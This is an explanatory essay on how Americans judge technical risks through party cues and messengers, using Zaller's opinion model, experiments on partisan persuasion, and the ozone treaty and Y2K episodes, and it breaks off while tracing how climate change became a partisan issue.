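# Political communication about technical risks: framing, messengers and bipartisan ownership

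## How people judge technical risks they cannot check themselves

A technical risk is a danger whose causes and size only specialists can measure, such as a thinning ozone layer, a new virus or an unsafe computer system. Political communication about technical risks covers what politicians, scientists, companies and campaigners tell the public about them, and how the public responds. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats both backed action to protect the ozone layer and to repair computers before the year 2000, but they split over climate change and COVID-19 vaccination. A newer case is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass harm through misuse or loss of human control. How people decide whom to believe helps explain why responses differ so much from one risk to the next.

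### Why people rely on others

Almost nobody can test a technical risk in person. Measuring chlorine in the upper atmosphere, for example, takes instruments and training. Learning enough to form an independent view would take months, and a single vote would hardly change what the government does, so for most people the effort is not worthwhile. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance", and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) uses his idea to explain why the public knows little about climate science. In a 1997 Pew survey that the paper cites, 38% of respondents could not say even roughly what the "greenhouse effect" was, and took it for an advance in agriculture or a style of architecture. Three years later, 54% of respondents to another national survey believed that a hole in the atmosphere caused it.

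People who lack the facts about a technical risk still form opinions about it, using shortcuts. Some rely on their own senses and treat a cold week as evidence about the climate. More often, they look for someone who seems knowledgeable. They then need skill in judging advisers, and party is one of the most common criteria Americans use.

A town deciding whether to replace its lead water pipes can illustrate most of the terms that describe this process. A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. The mayor, for example, can talk about children's health or about house prices. The *messenger*, or source, is the person or body to whom people attribute a message, such as a local doctor whose name is on the leaflet. A *party cue*, such as the headline "Democrats back pipe plan", is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use as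 a shortcut to forming their own view. A person's *in-party* is the party they identify with, and the *out-party* is the opposing one. If 70% of the town's Democrats and 45% of its Republicans support the plan, the *partisan gap* is 25 percentage points.

*Salience* is how important people consider an issue relative to others, whichever side they take. A resident may favour new pipes but still tell a pollster that rent is the town's biggest problem. A party has *issue ownership* when the public sees it as caring more about an issue or handling it better. For example, voters may assume, before hearing any plan, that Republicans will be tougher on crime. A risk is under *bipartisan ownership* when leaders of both parties have visibly committed themselves to dealing with it, as when a Republican mayor and the Democratic leader of the council open the pipe works together.

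### Zaller's model: receive, accept, sample

The most influential account of how elite messages become public opinion comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who published it in 1992 in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. "Elites" here means the people with regular access to a large audience: politicians, officials, journalists, prominent experts and activists. A teaching handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, reduces the theory to four axioms. Put in order, with the elites' part added at the start, they give this sequence:

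1. Elites send out messages about an issue, many of which carry a party cue.
2. People receive those messages in proportion to their attention. Someone who follows politics closely hears and understands more of them.
3. People resist messages that clash with their loyalties and values, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A person who has never learned which party favours a policy has no partisan reason to reject an argument for it.
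4. When a pollster asks a question, people average over whatever considerations come to mind first, and recent ones come most easily.

How people respond to a technical risk depends on whether party leaders agree about it. If leaders of both parties call the risk serious, attentive Democrats and Republicans both hear this from someone they trust and become more concerned. If the leaders disagree, attentive people hear both messages but accept only the one from their own side. Inattentive people hear little of either message, so their views change little.

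A simple calculation, much cruder than Zaller's own equations, shows why the gap between the parties should be widest among attentive people. Suppose half of each party initially supports action. A share *r* of people receive their leaders' message, and a share *a* of the recipients who did not already hold the leaders' position adopt it. When both parties' leaders favour action, support in each party rises to 50 + 50*ra* percent and no gap appears. When Republican leaders oppose action, Democratic support still rises by 50*ra* points, but Republican support falls by the same amount, which leaves a gap of 100*ra* points. If *a* is one half, the gap is 10 points in a group where 20% receive the message and 40 points in a group where 80% do. If both parties' leaders had favoured action, support in both parties would have reached 55% in the first group and 70% in the second.

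The response to a 1971 speech by Richard Nixon is evidence for the united case. That summer he announced wage and price controls, reversing his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. Zaller (1992) recounts in *The mainstream and polarization effects* that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists, who already tended to favour controls, barely moved, and the public as a whole became about 10 points more favourable over the following weeks. The most attentive people whose leader had changed his position moved furthest, as expected under the model.

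Smoking is a closer match because it is a technical risk. Hochschild (2012), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, treats it as a case of the public following a settled elite view. The Surgeon General first reported on the harm in 1964 and issued more reports almost every year for four decades. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly everyone. Yearly consumption per adult fell from 4,345 cigarettes in 1963 to just under 1,700 in 2006, and the decline was steepest among the best educated. Warning labels and a ban on broadcast advertising were introduced in the same years, so not all of the change can be attributed to the elite message.

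Zaller's main case of divided elites is the Vietnam War. The Senate authorised force in 1964 by 88 votes to 2, and opinion leaders mostly backed the war. As an antiwar message emerged, well-informed liberals turned against the war between 1964 and 1966, while moderately informed liberals became more supportive. The moderately informed had heard the louder pro-war message but not yet the newer one from their own side. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, considers this divergence his clearest evidence, because it is hard to explain if people slowly reasoned their way to a position. They would have had to reason in opposite directions depending on how much news they followed.

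Later surveys show the same pattern on other subjects. In December 2007, with a Republican president running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By December 2011, with a Democrat in the White House, Republicans were more worried. In both years the gap between the parties was widest among the well informed. Opinions also cluster in ways that no common logic explains. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in 2008, 63% of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, against 11% of those who wanted to stay. Zaller concedes that surveys taken at a single time cannot prove that leaders caused the pattern, but he finds it difficult to see what else would link opinions about the war to opinions about the climate. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes a similar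 pattern for education, with wider party differences among college graduates than among other people on issues where party leaders openly disagree.

Under the theory, scientific consensus on a technical risk is not enough to produce the "united" condition, because most voters use party politicians as their guides. Hochschild lists global warming as a case where the public failed to follow a united elite, since climate scientists had agreed for years, but party politicians had not. Zaller had once told a parable, set in an imaginary "Purple Land", in which science-minded experts within each camp supplied the ideas that parties passed on to voters. By 2012 he had given up this account and thought that interest groups and activists do more than experts to decide what a party stands for.

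Zaller also came to doubt how far leaders can change public opinion. Politicians choose their positions partly by guessing what voters will punish, so they are sometimes anticipating public opinion when they appear to lead it. Some opinions are also very stable. Zaller cites panel data in which people's views on abortion in 1982 and 1997 correlated at 0.59, almost as strongly as their party identification (0.63). When the parties took opposite sides on abortion, some voters changed party instead of changing their minds. Few people hold views that firm about a risk they have only just heard of, which is a reason to expect party cues to influence opinion more in such cases.

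### What makes a messenger credible

Zaller's third step depends on which sources people accept. People judge a source partly by whether it knows the subject and partly by whether it would tell the truth about it. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) reviews earlier research and lists competence, objectivity, impartiality and fairness among the qualities that make a source persuasive. It treats shared identity as a further influence. Listeners may assume that a speaker from their own party, church or profession wants the same things they do.

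Expertise and honesty do not always go together. A chemist who works for a pesticide company may know more about the product than anyone else but still be an unreliable source on its safety, while an honest neighbour may know nothing about it. Expertise is also limited to particular subjects, which is why Bolsen and colleagues expected generals to be most persuasive about the security effects of climate change and climate scientists about its environmental effects.

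A statement against the speaker's own interest gives listeners more information than one that serves it, even when the same person makes both, because the speaker had a reason not to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its owner calls it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. Hearing "safe" should lower a listener's estimate of danger only from 50% to about 46%, since the owner would probably have said so anyway. The owner calls the plant dangerous in 5% of the safe cases and 20% of the dangerous ones, so hearing "dangerous" should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

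In politics, the equivalent is a *counter-stereotypical endorsement*, which is support for a position from someone whose party or group people expect to oppose it. For example, a union leader might back a cut in public-sector jobs. The reasoning works only if the audience knows what the speaker would normally say. It also fails if listeners decide that the speaker has changed sides, because the statement then no longer surprises them.

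### Do party loyalties distort reasoning?

Researchers agree that party cues influence opinion but disagree about why. One explanation is that a cue triggers loyalty, which leads to *motivated reasoning*, or weighing evidence so as to protect an existing belief or group loyalty. People seek out facts that suit them, rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion, and look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike. Dan Kahan's theory of *cultural cognition*, which he tested on the HPV vaccine among other subjects, applies this idea to danger and holds that people fit their risk perceptions to the values of the groups they belong to. This can be sensible for an individual, because one person's view of a distant risk doesn't change the risk but may lose that person friends.

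Another view is that people may disagree without distorting the evidence, because they all want the right answer but start with different trust in different sources. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about research on climate opinion in 2019. A Republican who discounts a climate scientist may be protecting an identity or may doubt that the scientist is reliable, and researchers cannot tell which from most studies. Alexander Coppock, in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, argued from a large set of survey experiments that people who begin on opposite sides usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they read the same information.

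Researchers can test the two views against each other by giving people an argument along with an opposing cue from their own party's leader. If loyalty blocks reasoning, the argument should then lose most of its force. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, ran this test in September 2021 on more than 5,000 Americans, who were either Republicans who had voted for Donald Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. The study covered 24 policy issues, including the death penalty, tariffs on Chinese imports and foreign aid. Each person answered on five of them (Tappin and Rand, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, an article for an MIT research initiative) and marked agreement or disagreement on a seven-point scale.

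Before answering, respondents saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding to be a poor source of intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. Comparing respondents who saw only the message with those who saw neither shows the message's effect when people aren't told their leader's position. Comparing those who saw both with those who saw only the leader's position shows its effect when they are told. If loyalty blocks arguments, the second effect should be clearly smaller.

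Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that learning a party leader's position pulled people towards it, but an opposing argument moved them back about as far as it would have without that cue. The result held across issues, demographic groups and kinds of cue. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the findings survived their additional checks.

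This is strong evidence against the idea that a party cue stops people from thinking, but cues may still distort judgment in weaker ways. Tappin and colleagues point out that their respondents saw only the leader's position, without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally supply. Hostility may matter too. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports an experiment that randomly altered people's feelings about the parties, then showed them evidence in civil or uncivil form. It found that evidence could change partisans' minds, but that hostility reduced the effect.

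Party cues can remain strong even when people are receptive to arguments. Alexander Agadjanian, in an LSE article (2020), reported that partisans tended to follow their leader even when other politicians in the party objected or when they knew more about the policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) examined what weakens this tendency. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, while encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. The two findings are compatible if information weakens a leader's influence without removing it.

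On balance, the experiments support the view that people update on evidence but start with different levels of trust. Arguments about a risk are therefore worth offering to both parties, but they may not bring the parties closer together. If the same evidence moves Democrats and Republicans up by five points each, the gap between them stays the same.

### Average support, the partisan gap and trust

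An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which outcome a researcher reports. A survey asks equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether they support compulsory safety tests for a new industrial chemical. A third of each group reads the proposal with no messenger, a third reads it attributed to a Republican senator, and a third reads it attributed to a Democratic senator.

| Invented results | No messenger | Republican messenger | Democratic messenger |
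|---|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 60% | 56% | 68% |
| Support among Republicans | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Average support | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Partisan gap | 20 points | 6 points | 36 points |
| Democrats' trust in the messenger (0–10) | – | 3 | 7 |
| Republicans' trust in the messenger (0–10) | – | 6 | 3 |

The Democratic senator raised support by 8 points in her own party and lowered it by 8 in the other, which left the average unchanged but nearly doubled the gap between the parties. The Republican senator raised the average by only 3 points but closed most of the gap. Average trust was higher for the Democrat, at 5 out of 10, than for the Republican, at 4.5, so a campaign that chose its messenger by trust ratings alone would pick the senator who widened the gap.

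Real experiments also show that trust in a messenger and support for a policy are only loosely linked. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports a conjoint experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In this type of experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a message at once. Compared with a messenger from the other party, one from the respondent's own party raised trust in the messenger by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for the technology rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points, about a third as much.

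### What survey experiments cannot show

Most of the evidence on frames and messengers comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly show respondents different messages and compare their answers. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the message. But the conditions are unusual, since respondents read a message they might have skipped at home and answer a question about it minutes later. The researcher has guaranteed what Zaller calls reception, the step at which most messages outside the laboratory fail.

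Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, observe that perhaps hundreds of experiments have shown party cues changing people's opinions, but that researchers know little about whether the effect outlasts the survey. A lasting effect would mean that people learned something from the cue, whereas one that fades within minutes would mean that the cue only brought a consideration to the top of their minds. Researchers cannot tell which happened if they question people only once.

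Campaigns outside a survey also face opponents. Bolsen and colleagues note that rhetoric casting doubt on a scientific consensus can undermine an otherwise persuasive message, so an effect measured without opposing messages may be larger than a real campaign would achieve. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) argues that most survey experiments test a single issue and so conceal how much the effect of cues varies across issues. A result for a familiar subject such as tariffs may not hold for a risk that most people have never considered.

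Changing behaviour is the hardest step. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that voters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those borrowed opinions little weight when they vote. Zaller considers this the result most damaging to his own book. An experiment can show that a message moved someone from "disagree" to "agree" on a safety law, but researchers have to measure separately whether that person will then get vaccinated, pay a higher fuel bill or vote against a senator who blocks the law.

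## The ozone layer and the year 2000 computer problem: risks both parties took up

Two American episodes come close to the "united" condition in Zaller's model, in which leaders of both parties call a risk serious. In March 1988 the Senate approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer with no votes against it. Ten years later a Republican and a Democrat ran a Senate committee that pressed the country to repair its computers before 1 January 2000. Nobody can rerun either case with a different frame or messenger, but the records show fairly well who persuaded whom, and they allow some checks on whether persuasion was what mattered.

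### From a hypothesis to a spray-can ban

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic gases in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. Almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

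Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but the hypothesis implicated aerosol spray cans, which were in most American bathrooms. Many consumers switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Gerald Ford's Republican administration proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans in 1976, and Jimmy Carter's Democratic administration completed it in 1978. This ban was comparatively easy because alternatives were already on sale. CFCs remained in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents, and political interest faded in the early 1980s.

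The ozone issue revived in May 1985, when British scientists reported in *Nature* that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Formal treaty negotiations began in December 1986 and ended in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, which committed its members to cut CFC production. For most of that time, scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole. Research aircraft made the decisive measurements only around the time of the Montreal conference, so the American government had settled its position before the strongest evidence was available.

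### Who persuaded Reagan

Ronald Reagan had campaigned against regulation, and his Cabinet was divided over the treaty. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) show that Secretary of State George Shultz, his deputy John Whitehead and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Lee Thomas, wanted a freeze on CFC production, then a 20% cut, then a further 30%. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with allies in the Commerce and Agriculture departments and the White House budget office. They questioned the science and particularly opposed the further 30% cut. In a February 1987 memo, White House aide Paul Gigot warned that the administration could end up allied with Germany's Green Party, a party cue that made the policy look wrong because of who else supported it.

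In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the freeze and the first 20% cut would eventually prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that the benefits were roughly 100 times the costs. The further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, only about 7% of the total, but the economists thought it was also worth the money. They did not count non-fatal skin cancers or cataracts.

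The economists' support was persuasive because they had been, in the words of talking points for the Cabinet discussion, "initially skeptical" of regulating CFCs. Their endorsement was counter-stereotypical, though its audience was a few dozen officials and not the public. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the study dismayed the treaty's opponents and swayed undecided officials.

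Reagan met the Cabinet council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that morning, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The papers don't show what changed his mind. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions, and the National Security Archive adds the economists' study and the weakness of the administration's conservatives during the Iran-Contra hearings. Two other suggested motives are guesses. Some writers point to the skin cancers Reagan had removed in 1985 and 1987. Eli Lehrer, an admirer of Reagan who runs a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler motive in R Street Institute's *The Montreal Protocol, a little treaty that could*, which was that the president loved nature.

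The White House chose not to publicise the decision, so Reagan did not lead public opinion as Nixon had with his televised reversal on price controls. Reagan's staff kept most of the disagreement out of public view, so Republican voters heard little opposition to the treaty from their own side.

### Hats and sunglasses

One part of the dispute did leak at the end of May 1987, when newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested a campaign of "personal protection", with people wearing hats, sunglasses and sun cream, as an alternative to limits on CFCs. The Los Angeles Times, in *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, quoted an aide who defended the idea on the grounds that a policy of regulation alone would conflict with Reagan's philosophy of small government.

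Conservation groups called Hodel's proposal the "Ray-Ban Plan", and a spokesman for the maker of Ray-Bans offered to set him up as a distributor. Several groups demanded his resignation. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out that "animals, crops, fish and wildlife aren't going to wear hats and sunglasses." A White House official told reporters that the proposal was not a serious option. According to TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*, Hodel's colleagues in the administration also criticized it within hours, and he backed down, saying he had only listed it as one of several options.

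The skin cancer frame helps explain why the proposal failed so badly. Campaigners and officials had presented ozone loss largely as a danger to human health, and the newspaper repeated a common estimate that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 20,000 more American cases of skin cancer a year. Hodel kept to that frame, treating the extra cancer as real and asking each citizen to deal with it, which made the consequences of doing nothing easy to picture. Doniger then widened the frame to include other living things, which can't put on hats. *The Montreal Protocol*, a law review article from the period, lists some of these other harms, including damage to plants and to the base of the food chain.

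The cancer frame was also useful inside the government, because economists have standard ways to value avoided deaths and could compare that value with industry's costs. A disrupted food chain is much harder to price. No one ran an experiment comparing the cancer frame with others, so its effect on public opinion is unknown. Despite the ridicule, Hodel's side, which Attorney General Edwin Meese quietly favoured, kept fighting until Reagan decided nearly four weeks later.

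### DuPont changes its position

DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, but for the next decade it argued that the evidence was insufficient. In September 1986 an alliance of American CFC producers and users announced that it would accept international limits, and DuPont soon did the same.

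The companies had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty. The State Department expected that, if negotiations failed, the courts would force the EPA to cut CFCs in the United States alone, while foreign competitors faced no such limit. American firms had already lost the spray-can market at home, while European firms still sold CFCs for that use. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the protocol imposed on the rest of the world a level of protection that American law already required.

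DuPont's change of position weakened Hodel's case, since he was resisting a treaty policy that the major manufacturers had endorsed. The company's acceptance of limits in 1986 may also have eased the Senate vote, but its better-known promise to stop making CFCs altogether came too late to do so. Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate on 21 December 1987 (EPA, *President Reagan on Montreal Protocol Ratification*, 1987). The Senate, which Democrats controlled, approved it 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*) after two minutes of debate (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*). DuPont did not announce that it would stop production until 24 March, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

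### The attempt to reopen the question in 1995

Some conservatives later tried to turn ozone into a party issue. The radio host Rush Limbaugh, who had millions of listeners, told his audience that volcanoes put far more chlorine into the stratosphere than CFCs did, but rain washes most volcanic chlorine out of the air before it gets that high. After Republicans won control of the House in 1994, Tom DeLay of Texas, a party leader there, introduced a bill to repeal the CFC phase-out, and John Doolittle of California introduced one to delay it. In September 1995 a House subcommittee held a hearing at which sceptical scientists disputed the link between CFCs and ozone loss. Three weeks later Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen for their work on ozone.

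Neither bill became law. Two Republican presidents had already supported the phase-out. Reagan had approved the treaty, and George H. W. Bush had signed the 1990 law that put it into effect and later moved the phase-out deadline up to the end of 1995. Bill Clinton, who could veto a repeal, also supported the phase-out. Chemical companies had built plants to make substitutes and would have lost money if cheap CFCs had stayed legal. The repeal campaign had a large audience and the support of some party leaders, but it had less time and less wealthy allies than opponents of climate policy had. It started about three months to a year before production was due to end, and no major industry paid for it.

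DeLay dismissed the Nobel Prize and kept his position, so the award did not end the argument. The investments and the law were probably bigger obstacles for him than the chemistry.

### A date fault in old software

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, dates from the 1960s, when computer memory was expensive and programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as "65" for 1965. The year 2000 would be stored as "00", which many programs would read as 1900. They would then sort records in the wrong order, get expiry dates wrong and miscalculate ages.

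Some of these errors appeared early. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how a Minnesota school invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". When Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999 as a test, the security system locked everyone in or out. Each fault was easy enough to fix, but nobody knew how many there were, and many could occur on the same day.

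Politicians from both parties took up the year 2000 problem early. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator, commissioned a study in 1996 and urged Clinton to put a presidential aide in charge. In the House, the Republican Stephen Horn held the first hearing that year and began grading federal agencies with report cards. Robert Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah, wrote to financial regulators, got some vague replies and held a hearing in July 1997. By the end of that hearing, according to the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Democrat Christopher Dodd had recognised how important the issue was.

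In April 1998 the Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, with Bennett, a Republican, as chairman and Dodd, a Democrat, as vice-chairman. Sponsors of AI bills have also paired up across parties. The committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes the letters as important because they moved responsibility from technical staff to top managers.

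John Koskinen, a former senior manager in the budget office, did the equivalent work in the White House. Clinton brought him back in February 1998 to chair a council on the problem. The council set up more than 25 working groups with industries such as electricity and banking. Worried that warnings would cause panic, it also published survey results and quarterly assessments, on the theory that people would behave sensibly if they trusted the information. In November 1999 Koskinen told a House hearing that basic services were ready but that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). A minor failure after that would not contradict what he had said.

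At first, companies said little about their own systems because a customer might sue over any statement that turned out to be wrong. Sharing test results with a competitor could also break antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which began as Bennett's bill and became law in October 1998, limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, says that large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and power companies held regional meetings on faults and fixes.

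A second law, in July 1999, discouraged lawsuits over year 2000 failures. Trial lawyers opposed it, and Clinton threatened to veto earlier versions before he signed a compromise. This law had the clearest losers of any part of the programme and caused the most political trouble.

The GAO credited sustained oversight by both parties for much of the progress on the year 2000 problem. Between May 1997 and December 1999, the share of major agencies' essential systems that were ready rose from 21% to 99.9%. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. Other estimates ran from $134 billion to $225 billion for the United States, and from about $300 billion to $500 billion for the world. Nobody had agreed on how to count the spending, and some of it went to new equipment that companies would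 have bought anyway.

### Repair or false alarm?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed for a time, some Medicare payments were late, and a New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 for a film recorded as a hundred years overdue. A few failures were more serious. In Britain, software that miscalculated mothers' ages gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

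Many people concluded that experts had invented the danger of the year 2000 computer problem. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% considered the problem mostly hype. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, the British commentator Daniel Finkelstein compared the officials who claimed success to a man selling tiger repellent on a London high street, who can truthfully say that no customer has been eaten.

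A quiet New Year was only weak evidence that the danger had been imaginary, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the danger was real or imaginary. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet New Year was 90% if the danger was real and engineers repaired the systems, and 99% if it was imaginary. A quiet New Year should then lower the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to about 48%. Systems that nobody repaired provide much stronger evidence. If a real danger left those systems only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, their running without trouble should lower the probability from 50% to about 17%.

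In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on the year 2000 problem was wasted. Italy began its official programme only in February 1999 and confined repairs to critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Neither did many small American businesses that had done little to prepare. One consultancy had expected 35% of all failures to occur during 1999, but no failures of critical systems were reported that year. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

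Quiggin also explains why so few people argued against the repairs beforehand. A manager who did so would save the company some money if he was right, but would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if he was wrong. Repairing everything carried no such risk, and he could take credit if nothing went wrong.

Koskinen argued in January 2000 that repair had prevented the failures, and engineers had found faults that support his claim. In tests, a Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators moved the date forward, and about 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Martyn Thomas, who collected these examples, had led the year 2000 business of the consultancy Deloitte and so had a reason to defend the work. But he concedes that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the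 threat, partly to make sales.

The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reported that the tiny sum often quoted for Italy's spending covered only the running costs of a coordinating office and left out billions spent by ministries and businesses. Late starters also benefited from earlier work. According to Martyn Thomas, automatic tools cut the cost of repair from one or two dollars per line of code to a few cents. Quiggin replies that Australia could have waited for cheaper tools too, which may be true, but someone had to pay to develop them.

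The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from the Senate committee itself. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last months of 1999, test results pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The evidence suggests that repairs to essential systems prevented real harm, and that checking everything else prevented much less. The committee insisted that all the spending was necessary, but it was judging a programme it had promoted.

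Ozone protection also prevented harm that people never saw, but it has not raised the same doubts as the year 2000 programme. Scientists could watch the hole form, measure the chlorine and track the recovery after CFC production fell. An international assessment in 2022 found the ozone layer on course to recover within decades. The year 2000 programme produced no such measurements, and its officials published no plan in advance for comparing repaired systems with unrepaired ones.

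### Why the parties agreed

The two cases differ enough to test some common explanations for why both parties took up these risks. A fixed deadline can't be essential, because ozone loss had none until the treaty created one. A cheap solution can't be essential either, because good replacements for CFCs in refrigerators were still in development when governments signed the protocol, and repairing computers cost Americans at least $100 billion.

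The absence of powerful losers fits both cases better. CFC makers could sell the replacements, and no company profited from two-digit dates. Phillimore and Davison, in *A precautionary tale*, observe that the corporations and governments behind the year 2000 effort routinely opposed early action on environmental dangers such as global warming. The organisations that paid for Y2K repairs were largely protecting themselves. Still, a lack of powerful losers does not guarantee agreement. Hodel opposed the ozone treaty on principle after the manufacturers had accepted limits, and he might have won without Shultz and the economists.

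A calmer political period only partly explains the cooperation between the parties. The House impeached Clinton in December 1998 on a vote that mostly followed party lines, and the Senate acquitted him the following February. Bennett and Dodd's committee kept working throughout and published its first report 12 days after the acquittal. Polarization does seem to have made agreement less complete. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs, as Daly reported in *Senate ratifies international climate deal on refrigerants*. Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans voted in favour, but support was no longer unanimous.

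Sponsorship by both parties is the hardest explanation to test, since an issue with few losers attracts sponsors from both parties anyway. In the ozone case, persuasion probably mattered most inside the Cabinet, where the economists' study and Shultz's intervention helped win the further 30% cut. The threat of court action, the earlier spray-can ban and the manufacturers' interests had already made some treaty likely. In the year 2000 case, auditors and fear of lawsuits would have pushed many companies to act even without pressure from senators. The hearings and letters made executives pay attention sooner, and the disclosure law let their engineers share information.

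## How climate change came to divide American voters

In August 1988, during a summer of drought and heat, the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". The Senate had approved the ozone treaty without a dissenting vote five months earlier, and global warming looked like another risk that both parties could address. It has since become one of the issues that divide them most. In 2001, majorities of both parties attributed rising temperatures to human activity. In March 2026, 90% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

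### From Bush's pledge to Inglis's defeat

Environmental protection still had support in both parties when Bush took office. Guber points out that Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, voted for a major clean air law in 1990, and that Jim Inhofe co-sponsored it in the House. But in 2015 Inhofe threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Members of Congress had tended to vote along party lines on environmental bills since the 1970s, but party only weakly predicted voters' views. Guber (2013) recounts in *A Cooling Climate for Change* that liberals and conservatives in earlier surveys worried about environmental problems about equally. They disagreed more when a question mentioned taxes or government spending.

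President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate convention at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. The summit alarmed conservative foundations and think tanks, which saw international environmental rules as a threat to free markets and began to organise against them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, gave them a specific treaty to oppose. Senators of both parties disliked its terms. In July 1997, before the protocol was adopted, they had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Bill Clinton's administration promoted the protocol anyway, with Vice-President Al Gore as its most visible advocate.

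A team led by the psychologist Jon Krosnick surveyed Americans before and after the Kyoto debate. Overall opinion had hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans had begun to follow the leaders they trusted. The shift was largest among people who knew little about global warming, perhaps because the debate was prominent enough to reach people who normally miss their leaders' messages. Basic beliefs had not yet split by party. In 1998, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

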